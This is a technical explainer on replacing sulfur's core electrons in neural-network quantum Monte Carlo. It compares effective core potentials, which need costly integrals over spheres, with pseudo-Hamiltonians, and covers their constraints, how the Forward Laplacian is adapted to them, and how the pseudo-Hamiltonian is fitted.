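Sulfur's ten core electrons increase the number of coordinates from 18 to 48, but the extra dimensions are only part of the problem. In conventional QMC, the computing time for an all-electron calculation grows with the nuclear charge $Z$ roughly as $Z^{5.5}$ to $Z^{6.5}$, according to *Reproducibility of fixed-node diffusion Monte Carlo across diverse community codes* (Della Pia, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Going from oxygen ($Z=8$) to sulfur ($Z=16$) multiplies the time by 45 to 90, much more than doubling the number of electrons would explain. The review *Applications of quantum Monte Carlo methods in condensed systems* (2010) attributes most of the computing time to large energy fluctuations near the nuclei, which have very little effect on chemical bonding.

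The hand calculation for hydrogen extends to a single electron around a nucleus of any charge. With $\psi=e^{-ar}$, the local energy becomes

$$E_L=-\frac{a^2}{2}+\frac{a-Z}{r},$$

and its standard deviation is $a\,|a-Z|$. Suppose $a$ is 1% too small. For hydrogen, the local energy then varies by about 0.01 Ha. For a sulfur nucleus, the same relative error makes it vary by 2.5 Ha, 256 times as much. Averaging over 4,096 independent samples would still leave a statistical error of about 40 mHa, or 25 times chemical accuracy. As in the hydrogen example, *Generalized Pairing Wave Functions and Nodal Properties* (2007) traces the growing fluctuations to the imperfect cancellation of kinetic and potential energy.

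The shape of the wavefunction is also hard for a network to represent. Sulfur's innermost orbital decays over roughly a sixteenth of the distance that hydrogen's does, so the network must represent sharp features near the nucleus and smooth ones further out. Neural networks are generally slow to learn rapid variations, and Fu and colleagues give this as one reason all-electron training is unstable and converges slowly. Sampling is also less efficient, as *DeepQMC* notes. A random move short enough for a core electron barely changes the position of a valence electron, and a longer one usually puts the core electron somewhere so improbable that the program rejects the move.

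Training also focuses on the core electrons, because it lowers the total energy and about 97% of a sulfur atom's energy comes from the core. According to *Deep learning quantum Monte Carlo for solids* (2024), most of the computational effort goes into these electrons, although they hardly affect the properties of interest. In heavy atoms, they also move fast enough for relativity to matter, which the standard Hamiltonian leaves out.

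### The effective core potential

Quantum chemists have long dealt with these problems by replacing the core electrons with a pseudopotential. The standard form is the effective core potential (ECP). For a valence electron at distance $r$ from the atom, it is

$$V^{\rm ECP}=V_{\rm local}(r)+\sum_{\ell}\sum_{m=-\ell}^{\ell}V_\ell(r)\,|\ell m\rangle\langle \ell m| .$$

The local part is an ordinary potential. Far from a sulfur atom, it approaches $-6/r$, because ten core electrons cancel ten of the sixteen units of nuclear charge.

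The symbols $|\ell m\rangle$ stand for spherical harmonics, a standard set of patterns describing how a function varies with direction around a point. There is one pattern with $\ell=0$ (s), which is the same in all directions, three with $\ell=1$ (p), and five with $\ell=2$ (d). The projector $|\ell m\rangle\langle\ell m|$ extracts the part of the wavefunction that follows one of these patterns, and $V_\ell(r)$ acts on that part alone. Different values of $\ell$ need different potentials because of the Pauli principle. Sulfur's core orbitals are all s or p, so the principle keeps valence s and p electrons out of them but does not restrict d electrons in this way.

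An operator of this kind is "semi-local". A fully local potential only multiplies the wavefunction at each point by a number. An ECP is local in distance from the nucleus but not in direction, so its effect on an electron depends on the wavefunction over the whole sphere centred on the nucleus and passing through the electron.

The ECP helps a network by replacing the steep attraction at the nucleus with a smooth potential and reducing the number of electrons. It can also include the effects of relativity on the core, as the widely used ccECP (correlation-consistent ECP) set does.

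### Why a sphere is expensive for a neural network

Li, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Fermionic Neural Network with Effective Core Potential*, were the first to combine an ECP with a neural wavefunction for molecules. For one electron and one atom, each $\ell$ contributes the following to the local energy:

$$V_\ell(r)\,\frac{2\ell+1}{4\pi}\int P_\ell(\cos\theta')\,\frac{\psi(\ldots,\mathbf{r}',\ldots)}{\psi(\ldots,\mathbf{r},\ldots)}\,d\Omega' .$$

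Here $\mathbf{r}$ is the electron's actual position, $\mathbf{r}'$ moves over the sphere, and $\theta'$ is the angle between them as seen from the nucleus. The other electrons stay fixed. $P_\ell$ is a Legendre polynomial, which is 1 for $\ell=0$ and $\cos\theta'$ for $\ell=1$.

This integral has a closed formula in Hartree-Fock theory, but not for a neural network. Li, Fan and colleagues therefore evaluate the network at the 12 corners of an icosahedron on the sphere and average the results with equal weights. This average is exact for any function made of patterns up to $\ell=5$. The program rotates the icosahedron at random for every sample to prevent a systematic error from higher patterns.

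A p orbital provides a check. Suppose the electron is on the axis of the orbital, so that the ratio of wavefunctions is $\cos\theta'$, and one corner of the icosahedron is at the electron's position. The 12 values of $\cos\theta'$ are then 1, $-1$, five times $1/\sqrt5$ and five times $-1/\sqrt5$. The average of $3\cos^2\theta'$, for $\ell=1$, is $(3+3+10\times\tfrac35)/12=1$, and the average of $\cos\theta'$, for $\ell=0$, is 0. The 12-point average therefore gives the full p potential and none of the s potential, as it should.

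The same 12 evaluations serve every $\ell$, but the program needs a new set for each pair of an electron and an atom. S₂ has 12 valence electrons and two atoms, which makes 24 pairs, so a single arrangement of the electrons requires 24 × 12 = 288 evaluations of the network. The functions $V_\ell$ vanish away from the atom, so a program can skip distant pairs. If each electron is close to only one atom, 144 evaluations remain. With 4,096 arrangements per training step, this is about 590,000 evaluations per step, and about 118 billion in a run of 200,000 steps.

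Conventional QMC also evaluates these integrals, but each evaluation takes little computation. Moving one electron changes only one column of a Slater determinant, and the program can update the old result in about $n^2$ operations. In FermiNet or LapNet, moving one electron changes every column, so the program must run the entire network again. Scherbela and colleagues partly avoid this with a network in which electrons influence each other's orbitals only within a fixed distance, so their program recalculates only the orbitals of nearby electrons after a move.

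### The first results with an ECP

Li, Fan and colleagues tested FermiNet with ccECP on atoms and on the monoxides of the metals from scandium to zinc. They timed single training steps with and without the ECP.

| Atom | Electrons, all-electron | Time (s) | Electrons, ECP | Time (s) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 31 | 2.9 | 3 | 0.086 | 34 |
| Krypton | 36 | 4.5 | 8 | 0.39 | 12 |
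| Scandium | 21 | 1.08 | 11 | 0.61 | 1.8 |
| Iron | 26 | 1.80 | 16 | 1.30 | 1.4 |
| Zinc | 30 | 2.59 | 20 | 2.16 | 1.2 |

The ECP saved a great deal of time where it removed nearly all the electrons, but for zinc, where it removed ten of 30, it saved less than a fifth. Zinc with an ECP also took twice as long as all-electron scandium, although the network handled 20 electrons for zinc and 21 for scandium. The integrals must account for most of that difference. These timings are for single atoms, and in a molecule an electron can be close to more than one atom.

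FermiNet's accuracy was good. All the atomic calculations used the same ECP, so their total energies can be compared. For the ten metals, FermiNet's energies were 3 to 18 mHa above the best coupled-cluster estimates and lower than those from DMC with millions of conventional determinants. For seven of the ten monoxides, the calculated energy needed to separate the metal from the oxygen was within 5 mHa of experiment. It was 8 to 17 mHa too low for the oxides of cobalt, copper and zinc. Li, Fan and colleagues suggest that the bond lengths, network size or incomplete training could be responsible, and note that the energies were still falling slowly after 500,000 steps.

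Removing the core did not remove every numerical problem either. Training for the cobalt, copper and zinc atoms sometimes broke down and produced invalid numbers. Discarding samples whose local energy was more than ten standard deviations from the average solved this. But the final energy depended on the cutoff, and other cutoffs gave energies about 10 mHa higher. This dependence had no firm explanation.

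### A further approximation in diffusion Monte Carlo

In VMC, the sphere integrals take a lot of computation but add no approximation beyond the ECP itself. DMC needs a further approximation because it uses the potential energy at each walker's position, and with an ECP that energy depends on how the wavefunction varies over the sphere. The wavefunction that DMC converges towards is represented only by the walkers, so there is no formula for evaluating it at other points.

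Zen, Brandenburg and colleagues (2019) explain in *A new scheme for fixed node diffusion quantum Monte Carlo with pseudopotentials* why treating the ECP as a rule for moving electrons around the sphere doesn't help. Some of the moves would have negative probabilities, which a simulation can't carry out. This is a sign problem in addition to the one from antisymmetry. There are three main ways around it.

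- The **locality approximation** evaluates the integrals with the trial wavefunction $\psi_T$ instead of the unknown one, replacing $\hat V\phi/\phi$ with $\hat V\psi_T/\psi_T$. The error shrinks with the square of the error in $\psi_T$, but *Continuum variational and diffusion quantum Monte Carlo calculations* (2010) points out that it can have either sign. The energy may therefore fall below the true ground state of the ECP Hamiltonian, and a lower result is no longer necessarily a better one.
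- **T-moves**, which Casula proposed in *Beyond the locality approximation in the standard diffusion Monte Carlo method*, carry out the moves that have positive probabilities and apply the locality approximation only to the rest. This restores the upper bound on the energy. It also removes a tendency of the walker population to explode near the nodes, though *Variational and Diffusion Quantum Monte Carlo Calculations with the CASINO Code* (2020) cautions that the error is not always smaller.
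- **Determinant localization**, from Zen and colleagues, evaluates the integrals with the determinants alone and leaves out the Jastrow factor. Different programs use different Jastrow factors and optimize them by random sampling, so omitting them makes results easier to reproduce. The price is that the treatment would not be exact even if $\psi_T$ were.

Della Pia and colleagues compared these schemes in eleven DMC programs by calculating the weak attraction between a water molecule and a methane molecule, which is about 27 meV (1 mHa). With the locality approximation, the results had a standard deviation of 7 meV, about a quarter of the attraction. With T-moves or determinant localization, the standard deviation was about 2 meV or less. The error is therefore manageable for light molecules, but Krogel and Reboredo report in *Hybridizing pseudo-Hamiltonians and non-local pseudopotentials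 in diffusion Monte Carlo* that moderate errors remain for some classes of molecules and solids.

Neural wavefunctions should have smaller locality errors, because they are closer to the exact solution. Determinant localization is less attractive for them, however. It gives reproducible results with conventional wavefunctions because their determinants usually come from a DFT calculation, which has no random element. A network's determinants come from random sampling, like the rest of the network. None of the three schemes avoids the integrals, so the program has to run the network over the spheres throughout the DMC simulation as well.

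### How the bottleneck moved

A rough count for S₂ shows how the Forward Laplacian changed the case for ECPs. It assumes that carrying one vector through the network takes about as much work as evaluating the network once, and that this work is proportional to the number of electrons. An all-electron calculation has 32 electrons and 96 coordinates, so the Forward Laplacian carries 98 vectors, or $98\times32\approx3{,}100$ units of work. With an ECP there are 12 electrons and 36 coordinates, and the count is as follows.

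| Work per electron arrangement in S₂ | All-electron | ECP |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy | 3,100 | 460 |
| Integrals over spheres | 0 | 1,700 to 3,500 |
| Total | 3,100 | 2,200 to 3,900 |

The lower figure for the integrals assumes that each electron is close to one atom, and the higher one counts every electron-atom pair. The estimate ignores sampling, parameter updates and LapNet's additional savings, but it suggests that the all-electron and ECP calculations need about the same amount of computation. With the Hessian route, both kinetic figures would be at least twice as large. The all-electron total would then be at least 6,300, and the ECP calculation would clearly need less computation.

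The integrals already took much of the time in 2021, as Li, Fan and colleagues suspected when changing the optimizer made little difference to the time per step. The ECP was still worthwhile then, because computing the kinetic energy of the core electrons would have taken even longer. Once the Forward Laplacian made kinetic energy fast to compute, the ECP no longer saved much time there, but its integrals took as long as before. Fu and colleagues identify these integrals as the new bottleneck, and for the sulfur molecules they timed, ECP runs took about as long as all-electron ones. They expect ECPs to keep an advantage for sodium, magnesium and aluminium, which have few valence electrons. For sulfur, a local operator that could replace the core without any integrals would leave little computation beyond the 460 units for kinetic energy.

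## How a pseudo-Hamiltonian replaces the core electrons

A pseudo-Hamiltonian (PH) describes the core with two functions of an electron's distance from the nucleus. One is an ordinary potential. The other changes the kinetic energy of motion around the nucleus, which makes the forces on s, p and d electrons differ without requiring an integral over a sphere. These two functions allow less freedom than an ECP, and one of them must also stay above a lower bound. These restrictions make good PHs hard to construct for some elements.

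### The operator

For one valence electron and one atom, the operator is

$$h(r)=\tfrac12\,\hat{\mathbf p}\,a(r)\,\hat{\mathbf p}+V_{\rm local}(r)+V_{L^2}(r)\,\hat L^2 .$$

The momentum operator $\hat{\mathbf p}$ is $-i\nabla$, so $\tfrac12\hat{\mathbf p}^2$ is the usual kinetic energy $-\tfrac12\nabla^2$. The function $a(r)$ rescales this kinetic energy, as if the electron had a mass of $1/a(r)$ instead of 1. The angular momentum about the nucleus is $\hat{\mathbf L}=\mathbf r\times\hat{\mathbf p}$, and its square $\hat L^2$ acts only on how the wavefunction varies with direction.

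Fu and colleagues set $a(r)=1$, which leaves two functions to determine. They follow earlier work on metals, including *Locality Error Free Effective Core Potentials for 3d Transition Metal Elements* (Ichibha, Nikaido and colleagues, 2023). The theory does not require this choice, but most programs that prepare trial wavefunctions cannot handle a mass that varies with position. With $a(r)=1$, such a program can treat a PH as an ECP with an unlimited number of angular-momentum components, which the user can truncate. Ichibha and colleagues kept the components up to $\ell=7$ in their coupled-cluster calculations.

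The notation in the papers can mislead. Ichibha and colleagues write the kinetic factor as $1+a(r)$, which gives a normal mass when $a=0$, but they state the choice as $a=1$. In their main text, Fu and colleagues add $h(r)$ to a Hamiltonian that already contains the kinetic energy. Taken literally, this would count the kinetic energy twice. Their supplementary derivation counts it once, as the formula above does.

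### In what sense the operator is local

The PH is not fully local, because $\hat L^2$ contains derivatives. With the nucleus at the origin,

$$\hat L^2\psi=-\sum_{\alpha,\beta}\big(r^2\delta_{\alpha\beta}-r_\alpha r_\beta\big)\frac{\partial^2\psi}{\partial r_\alpha\,\partial r_\beta}+2\sum_\alpha r_\alpha\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial r_\alpha}.$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ run over $x$, $y$ and $z$, and $\delta_{\alpha\beta}$ is 1 if $\alpha = \beta$ and 0 otherwise. Every derivative on the right is taken at the electron's own position. The PH is therefore local in the same sense as the kinetic energy, and a program never has to evaluate $\psi$ anywhere else.

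We can check the formula on two functions. For the p function $\psi=z$, the second derivatives are zero and the last term gives $2z$. For the d function $\psi=xy$, the mixed derivative contributes $2xy$ and the last term $4xy$, for a total of $6xy$. In general, $\hat L^2$ multiplies a function with angular momentum $\ell$ by $\ell(\ell+1)$, which is 0 for s, 2 for p, 6 for d and 12 for f.

This property gives a second way to write the operator. If $\hat P_{\rm s}$, $\hat P_{\rm p}$ and so on are the ECP's projectors, added up over all the patterns of each type, then

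$$\hat L^2=0\,\hat P_{\rm s}+2\,\hat P_{\rm p}+6\,\hat P_{\rm d}+12\,\hat P_{\rm f}+\cdots$$

An infinite sum of projectors with weights $\ell(\ell+1)$ is easier to handle than the four projectors (one s and three p) in sulfur's ECP, because it exactly equals a formula made of derivatives. A sum that stops after s and p has no such formula, so a program has to calculate it by integrating over the sphere.

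### One function for every angular momentum

The weights also cause the PH's main limitation. An ECP for sulfur has separate functions for the s and p components, and its local part acts on d and all higher components. The PH has to produce all of these from $V_{\rm local}$ and $V_{L^2}$.

| Component | $\ell(\ell+1)$ | Potential in the ECP | Potential in the PH |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | $V^{\rm ECP}_{\rm local}+V_0$ | $V^{\rm PH}_{\rm local}$ |
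| p | 2 | $V^{\rm ECP}_{\rm local}+V_1$ | $V^{\rm PH}_{\rm local}+2V_{L^2}$ |
| d | 6 | $V^{\rm ECP}_{\rm local}$ | $V^{\rm PH}_{\rm local}+6V_{L^2}$ |

Suppose the PH should match the ECP in all three rows. The s row gives $V^{\rm PH}_{\rm local}=V^{\rm ECP}_{\rm local}+V_0$. Putting this into the d row gives

$$V_{L^2}=-\tfrac16 V_0 .$$

Both functions are now fixed, but the p row remains. It requires $V_0-\tfrac13V_0=V_1$, or

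$$2V_0(r)=3V_1(r)$$

at every distance $r$. For example, if s electrons feel a potential 3 Ha higher than d electrons at some distance, p electrons must feel one exactly 2 Ha higher. An ordinary ECP is free of this constraint and could use any value for p.

Real ECPs do not obey the constraint, so they have to be modified before the matching can work. For the transition metals, Ichibha and colleagues kept $V_0$ and replaced $V_1$ with $\tfrac23V_0$, because the 3p electrons of those metals matter much less for bonding than the 3d and 4s electrons. In sulfur the 3p electrons form the bonds, so Fu and colleagues kept $V_1$ and replaced $V_0$ with $\tfrac32V_1$. Both replacements are only starting points, and numerical fitting then adjusts the functions to restore the atom's properties.

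The PH also differs from the ECP for components above d. For f electrons, the matched PH gives $V^{\rm ECP}_{\rm local}-V_0$ instead of the ECP's $V^{\rm ECP}_{\rm local}$, and the discrepancy grows with $\ell$. It should have little effect in sulfur, whose valence electrons have mostly s and p character. An f component also falls off as $r^3$ towards the nucleus, so it is small where $V_0$ is large.

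### The lower bound and the collapse

The second constraint comes from combining the new term with the kinetic energy. The usual kinetic energy consists of a radial part and a rotational part:

$$-\tfrac12\nabla^2=-\frac{1}{2r^2}\frac{\partial}{\partial r}\Big(r^2\frac{\partial}{\partial r}\Big)+\frac{\hat L^2}{2r^2}.$$

Adding $V_{L^2}\hat L^2$ changes only the rotational part, which becomes

$$\frac{1+2r^2V_{L^2}(r)}{2r^2}\,\hat L^2 .$$

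An electron therefore moves around the nucleus as though its mass were $1/(1+2r^2V_{L^2})$, while its mass for motion towards or away from the nucleus stays at 1. The constraint is that this rotational mass must be positive:

$$1+2r^2V_{L^2}(r)>0 .$$

If the inequality fails in some range of distances, the Hamiltonian has no lowest energy. For example, at $r=1$ bohr (the atomic unit of length, about 0.53 Å) with $V_{L^2}=-0.6$ Ha, the factor in front of $\hat L^2$ is $(1-1.2)/2=-0.1$. A wavefunction confined to a thin shell at this distance has a rotational energy of $-0.2$ Ha for $\ell=1$, $-11$ Ha for $\ell=10$ and about $-1{,}000$ Ha for $\ell=100$. Its radial energy stays the same, so the total energy falls without limit as $\ell$ increases.

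Adding up many patterns of high $\ell$ produces a narrow spike, so Fu and colleagues describe the failure as the wavefunction collapsing into an infinitely sharp peak around the nucleus. The variational principle does not prevent this, because it only guarantees that the average energy never falls below the lowest exact energy, and here no lowest energy exists. Training minimizes the energy, so it would drive a flexible network towards the collapse.

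With the matched value $V_{L^2}=-V_0/6$, the bound becomes

$$V_0(r)<\frac{3}{r^2},$$

or 12 Ha at half a bohr, 3 Ha at one bohr and 0.75 Ha at two. It limits how strongly the potential can repel s electrons compared with d electrons. Some repulsion is necessary, because the Pauli principle keeps valence s electrons out of the core's s orbitals. Very close to the nucleus, any finite $V_0$ satisfies the bound, so the difficulty arises further out, where the core still repels s electrons but $3/r^2$ has already become small.

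The bound also means that the lowest p level must be higher than the lowest s level, and the lowest d level higher still, because the rotational energy is positive and grows with $\ell$. An atom whose valence levels are in a different order cannot have an accurate PH. This rules out iron if the pseudopotential replaces all 18 electrons of the argon core, because the lowest remaining s, p and d levels are then 4s, 4p and 3d, and 3d is below 4p. Replacing only the ten electrons of the neon core leaves 3s, 3p and 3d, which are in the right order.

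The smaller core gives the network 16 electrons for each iron atom instead of eight. Ichibha and colleagues note that ECPs with a neon core are also generally more transferable in these metals, so the extra electrons are not purely a drawback of the PH. They also list some first-row elements as difficult, probably because the core of an atom such as carbon contains only s electrons. This core repels valence s electrons but not p electrons, so the p potential has to be much lower than the s potential close to the nucleus, and $V_{L^2}$ has to be strongly negative there.

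### How the Forward Laplacian absorbs the extra term

Adding $\hat L^2$ to the Hamiltonian introduces mixed derivatives such as $\partial^2\psi/\partial x\,\partial y$. The Forward Laplacian carries only the sum of the unmixed second derivatives through the network, so it does not give the mixed ones separately. Fu and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the coordinates in which the Forward Laplacian takes that sum.

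They first collect everything that multiplies a second derivative into a symmetric 3×3 matrix for each electron:

$$A_{\alpha\beta}=\tfrac12\delta_{\alpha\beta}+\sum_I V_{L^2,I}(r_I)\big(r_I^2\,\delta_{\alpha\beta}-r_{I,\alpha}\,r_{I,\beta}\big).$$

The sum runs over the atoms that have a PH, and $\mathbf r_I$ is the electron's position relative to nucleus $I$. The factor $\tfrac12$ comes from the ordinary kinetic energy. With a single atom, the matrix has a simple meaning. Its eigenvalue (the factor by which it stretches a vector in a particular direction) is $\tfrac12$ along the radius and

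$$\tfrac12+r^2V_{L^2}(r)$$

in the two directions across it. The lower bound on $V_{L^2}$ is exactly the condition that these eigenvalues are positive.

A symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues has a real, symmetric square root $Q$, which satisfies $QQ=A$. To find it, one keeps the same directions and takes the square root of each eigenvalue. The new coordinates for the electron are

$$\mathbf v=Q^{-1}\mathbf r .$$

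The program calculates $Q$ at the electron's current position and treats it as constant while differentiating. Since $\mathbf r=Q\mathbf v$, the chain rule gives

$$\sum_\alpha\frac{\partial^2\psi}{\partial v_\alpha^2}=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}(QQ^{\top})_{\alpha\beta}\frac{\partial^2\psi}{\partial r_\alpha\,\partial r_\beta}=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}A_{\alpha\beta}\frac{\partial^2\psi}{\partial r_\alpha\,\partial r_\beta}.$$

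The left-hand side is an ordinary Laplacian, which the Forward Laplacian can compute. The right-hand side contains all the second derivatives that the PH needs, including the mixed ones. (Fu and colleagues define the root by $A=Q^{\top}Q$ instead of $QQ^{\top}$, but for a symmetric $Q$ the two products are equal.)

The algorithm normally starts with a gradient of $(1,0,0)$ for the coordinate $x$, and the corresponding unit vectors for $y$ and $z$. With a PH, it starts with the rows of $Q$ instead, and the rest of the algorithm is unchanged. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DOF*, had already worked out this approach for second-order operators in general. They show that when the matrix is positive, the starting values are the only difference from the Forward Laplacian, so existing software can do the calculation.

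For example, if $r=1$ bohr and $V_{L^2}=0.1$ Ha, with the electron on the $z$ axis at $(0,0,1)$, the eigenvalue along the radius is 0.5 and the two perpendicular to it are $0.5+0.1=0.6$. The axes line up with these directions, so $Q$ is diagonal, with entries $\sqrt{0.6}\approx0.775$ for $x$ and $y$ and $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.707$ for $z$. The d function $\psi=2z^2-x^2-y^2$ is a suitable test function because its exact answer is easy to find.

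| Quantity | Value | Gradient in $\mathbf v$ | Laplacian in $\mathbf v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | (0.775, 0, 0) | 0 |
| $y$ | 0 | (0, 0.775, 0) | 0 |
| $z$ | 1 | (0, 0, 0.707) | 0 |
| $\psi$ | 2 | (0, 0, 2.83) | −0.4 |

The last Laplacian is $4\times0.5-2\times0.6-2\times0.6=-0.4$. Its contribution to the energy has the opposite sign, as for any kinetic energy, and is therefore $+0.4$.

The operator $\hat L^2$ also contains first derivatives, which contribute $2V_{L^2}\,\mathbf r\cdot\nabla\psi$. The same forward pass gives the gradient as 2.83 in the transformed coordinates. Dividing by 0.707 converts this to 4 in the original coordinates, so the term equals $2\times0.1\times1\times4=0.8$. The total is $0.4+0.8=1.2$.

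A direct calculation gives the same result. The ordinary Laplacian of this function is zero, and $\hat L^2$ multiplies a d function by 6, so the answer should be $0.1\times6\times2=1.2$. Dividing by $\psi=2$ gives a contribution of 0.6 Ha to the local energy.

If the electron moves off the axis to $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, still one bohr from the nucleus, the matrix has off-diagonal entries of $-0.05$. Its eigenvalues are still 0.5 and 0.6, and the procedure works as before. If $V_{L^2}$ were $-0.6$, the eigenvalues perpendicular to the radius would be $-0.1$, and $Q$ would contain the square root of a negative number.

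Real calculations use $\ln|\psi|$. The derivative part of the local energy then becomes

$$-\sum_k\left[\frac{\partial^2\ln|\psi|}{\partial v_k^2}+\left(\frac{\partial\ln|\psi|}{\partial v_k}\right)^2\right]+2\sum_{i,I}V_{L^2,I}(r_{iI})\;\mathbf r_{iI}\cdot\nabla_i\ln|\psi| ,$$

where $k$ runs over the new coordinates of all the electrons. Far from every atom with a PH, $V_{L^2}$ is zero and $Q$ is $\sqrt{1/2}$ in every direction, which restores the usual factor of $\tfrac12$.

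The extra work is small because each electron needs the root of only one 3×3 matrix, which takes almost no time compared with running the network. The number of vectors carried through the network stays the same (38 for the 12 valence electrons of S₂), and the 144 to 288 network evaluations for the ECP's integrals are no longer needed. The change of coordinates never mixes the coordinates of different electrons, so a feature that depended on a single electron still does, and LapNet keeps the zero derivatives that make it fast.

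In a molecule, the contributions of different atoms to $A$ add up, so two negative contributions could together make an eigenvalue negative even if each atom satisfies the bound alone. This could happen only where both cores act on the same electron. $V_{L^2}$ fades quickly with distance, so this overlap should be small at ordinary bond lengths.

The coordinate change would also work if $a(r)$ varied, because only the entries of $A$ and the first-derivative term would change. The neural network would therefore work without the restriction to $a(r)=1$, which comes from the conventional programs used to construct PHs. Fu and colleagues mention more general pseudopotentials as one way to improve the fit.

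### What a PH does in diffusion Monte Carlo

The same matrix removes DMC's locality error, which comes from estimating an ECP's integrals with the trial wavefunction. Fujimaru, Ichibha and colleagues describe in *Development of Hybrid Potential for the Fixed-Node Diffusion Monte Carlo Method* how a PH changes the size of the walkers' random steps. For a time step $\tau$, the variance of a step is $\tau$ along the radius and $(1+2r^2V_{L^2})\,\tau$ across it. In the example above, with $\tau=0.01$, the typical step is 0.100 bohr along the radius and 0.110 bohr across it.

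The first-derivative term adds a small radial drift. A straight sideways step takes a walker slightly further from the nucleus, and the drift corrects for the change in step size, so the extra term only moves walkers around the nucleus.

If the lower bound holds, every variance is positive and the simulation can carry out all the moves. It needs no locality approximation or T-moves, and the fixed-node energy is again an upper bound on the ground-state energy of the Hamiltonian in use. Errors from the nodes and the finite time step remain, as does any error in the PH itself.

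### Why physicists developed it, and why so few used it

Bachelet, Ceperley and Chiocchetti proposed the PH in 1989 for Green's function Monte Carlo, a close relative of DMC. Their simulations gave accurate ionization energies, electron affinities and binding energies for a set of atoms and two-atom molecules. Foulkes and Schlüter studied pseudopotentials with position-dependent electron masses in 1990, and Li, Ceperley and Martin calculated the cohesive energy of silicon in 1991. *Pseudohamiltonians and Quantum Monte Carlo* (Bosin, Fiorentini and colleagues, 1992) presented a new way of generating PHs from density functional theory.

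After that, most of the field settled on ECPs. Krogel and Reboredo attribute this to the difficulty of producing adequate PHs. Ichibha and colleagues, citing Foulkes and Schlüter, write that it is hard to satisfy the required order of the energy levels, and harder still to describe several angular-momentum components accurately at once.

Interest in pseudo-Hamiltonians returned once other errors in DMC had shrunk. For the metals from scandium to zinc, Ichibha and colleagues put the locality error at 0.2 to 0.3 eV per atom (7 to 11 mHa) in cohesive energies and related properties, which is about ten times the remaining error of the best ECPs. The locality error also depends on the quality of the trial wavefunction, so subtracting one calculation from another does not reliably cancel it.

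Krogel and Reboredo returned to the idea in 2020 with hybrid potentials, in which a PH represents most of the core's effect and a smaller set of projectors represents the rest. Without a Jastrow factor, the locality error fell in proportion to the energy that came from the projectors. With a Jastrow factor, as in practical calculations, the improvement was smaller for metals with more d electrons. In a conference talk the same year, they also reported that simply dividing the components between the two parts did not reduce the error, although it brought the results of the locality approximation and T-moves closer together.

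Two years later, Bennett, Reboredo and colleagues (2022) constructed a complete PH for a transition metal, cobalt, in *High Accuracy Transition Metal Effective Cores for the Many-Body Diffusion Monte Carlo Method*. It reached chemical accuracy in many of their tests, as the best ECPs do. Ichibha and colleagues extended the set in 2023 to the seven metals from chromium to zinc.

The aim of all this was accuracy rather than speed, since an ECP's integrals take little time in conventional QMC. Accuracy improved only in DMC, because VMC has no locality error. With a neural network, removing the integrals becomes worthwhile for speed alone, in both VMC and DMC. Fu and colleagues consider this the more important use of PHs.

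The old constraints still limit which elements can benefit. In a 2026 conference talk, *Development of Hybrid Potentials to Suppress Locality Errors*, Ichibha, Fujimaru and colleagues report that reliable PHs for scandium, titanium and vanadium proved infeasible, so they are developing hybrids for these metals instead. Fujimaru and colleagues are doing the same for the elements from aluminium to chlorine, which include the three with new PHs. In conventional DMC, a hybrid with weak projectors can be a good compromise because the remaining locality error may be small. In a neural calculation, even weak projectors require running the network over spheres for every electron within their range, so a hybrid would save less time than a pure PH.

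## How the pseudo-Hamiltonian is fitted for each element

Each element has its own pair of functions, $V_{\rm local}(r)$ and $V_{L^2}(r)$. Fu and colleagues find them by adjusting the PH until it gives the same energies as an established ECP for single atoms and small molecules. The fit does not involve the neural network, and the PH stays fixed during the network's training.

The procedure for sulfur has two nested loops and a final fit:

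1. The inner loop adjusts the PH to match the ECP in Hartree-Fock calculations, which take little time. A cost function measures the mismatch as a weighted sum of several errors.
2. The program then calculates the binding curves of S₂ and FeS (the energy at a range of bond lengths) with CCSD(T), and records the mean absolute difference between the PH and ECP results.
3. The outer loop uses that difference to choose new weights for the cost function and runs the inner loop again, for 50 rounds in all.
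4. A final fit with the best weights replaces some of the Hartree-Fock targets with approximate CCSD(T) ones.

### The starting functions

The starting functions come from BFD, an older ECP named after its developers, Burkatzki, Filippi and Dolg. Ichibha and colleagues had chosen it for their transition metals because its formula is simple. The sulfur PH is fitted to match the more recent ccECP. Because the ccECP accounts for relativistic effects, a PH fitted to it does too, even though the PH has no relativistic term of its own.

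BFD does not satisfy the PH's two constraints. To keep the s and p potentials in the required ratio, the program always calculates $V_0$ from $V_1$. To help satisfy the lower bound, Fu and colleagues add a correction to $V_{L^2}$:

$$V'_{L^2}(r)=V_{L^2}(r)+c_1e^{-3r^2}+c_2e^{-5r^2}+c_3e^{-7r^2}.$$

The program adjusts the three coefficients but not the exponents. Even the widest of the three terms falls to 5% of its central value by one bohr, so the correction acts only close to the nucleus.

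### The cost function

The inner loop minimizes

$$O=\omega_1O_{\rm energy}+\omega_2O_{\rm norm}+\omega_3O_{\rm excitation}+\omega_4O_{\rm binding}+\lambda O_{\rm bound},$$

where $\omega_1$ to $\omega_4$ and $\lambda$ are the weights. The first two terms describe the neutral atom in its ground state:

$$O_{\rm energy}=\sum_i\left[\frac{\varepsilon_i^{\rm PH}-\varepsilon_i^{\rm ECP}}{\varepsilon_i^{\rm ECP}}\right]^2,\qquad O_{\rm norm}=\sum_i\big[N_i^{\rm PH}-N_i^{\rm ECP}\big]^2 .$$

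Here $i$ runs over the valence orbitals, 3s and 3p, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the energy of orbital $i$. The norm $N_i$ is the probability of finding an electron in orbital $i$ more than 2.195 bohr from the nucleus, a cutoff radius taken from the ccECP. The orbitals may differ from the ECP's inside this radius, but they should have the same amount of charge outside it, where neighbouring atoms are.

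The next two terms compare energy differences:

$$O_{\rm excitation}=\sum_j\left[\frac{\Delta E_j^{\rm PH}-\Delta E_j^{\rm ECP}}{\Delta E_j^{\rm ECP}}\right]^2,\qquad O_{\rm binding}=\sum_d\big[\Delta E_d^{\rm PH}-\Delta E_d^{\rm ECP}\big]^2 .$$

The index $j$ runs over states of the atom with charges from −1 to +5, which have from seven valence electrons down to one. For each charge, the fit includes the state with the most parallel spins and any states of lower spin. The range of charges matters because a sulfur atom gains or loses electron density depending on what it bonds to.

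The index $d$ runs over bond lengths of S₂. The bond in S₂ is about 3.6 bohr long, less than twice the cutoff radius, so the two atoms' cutoff regions overlap. Matching the norms of a single atom therefore can't guarantee an accurate description of the bond, and the binding term tests the bond directly.

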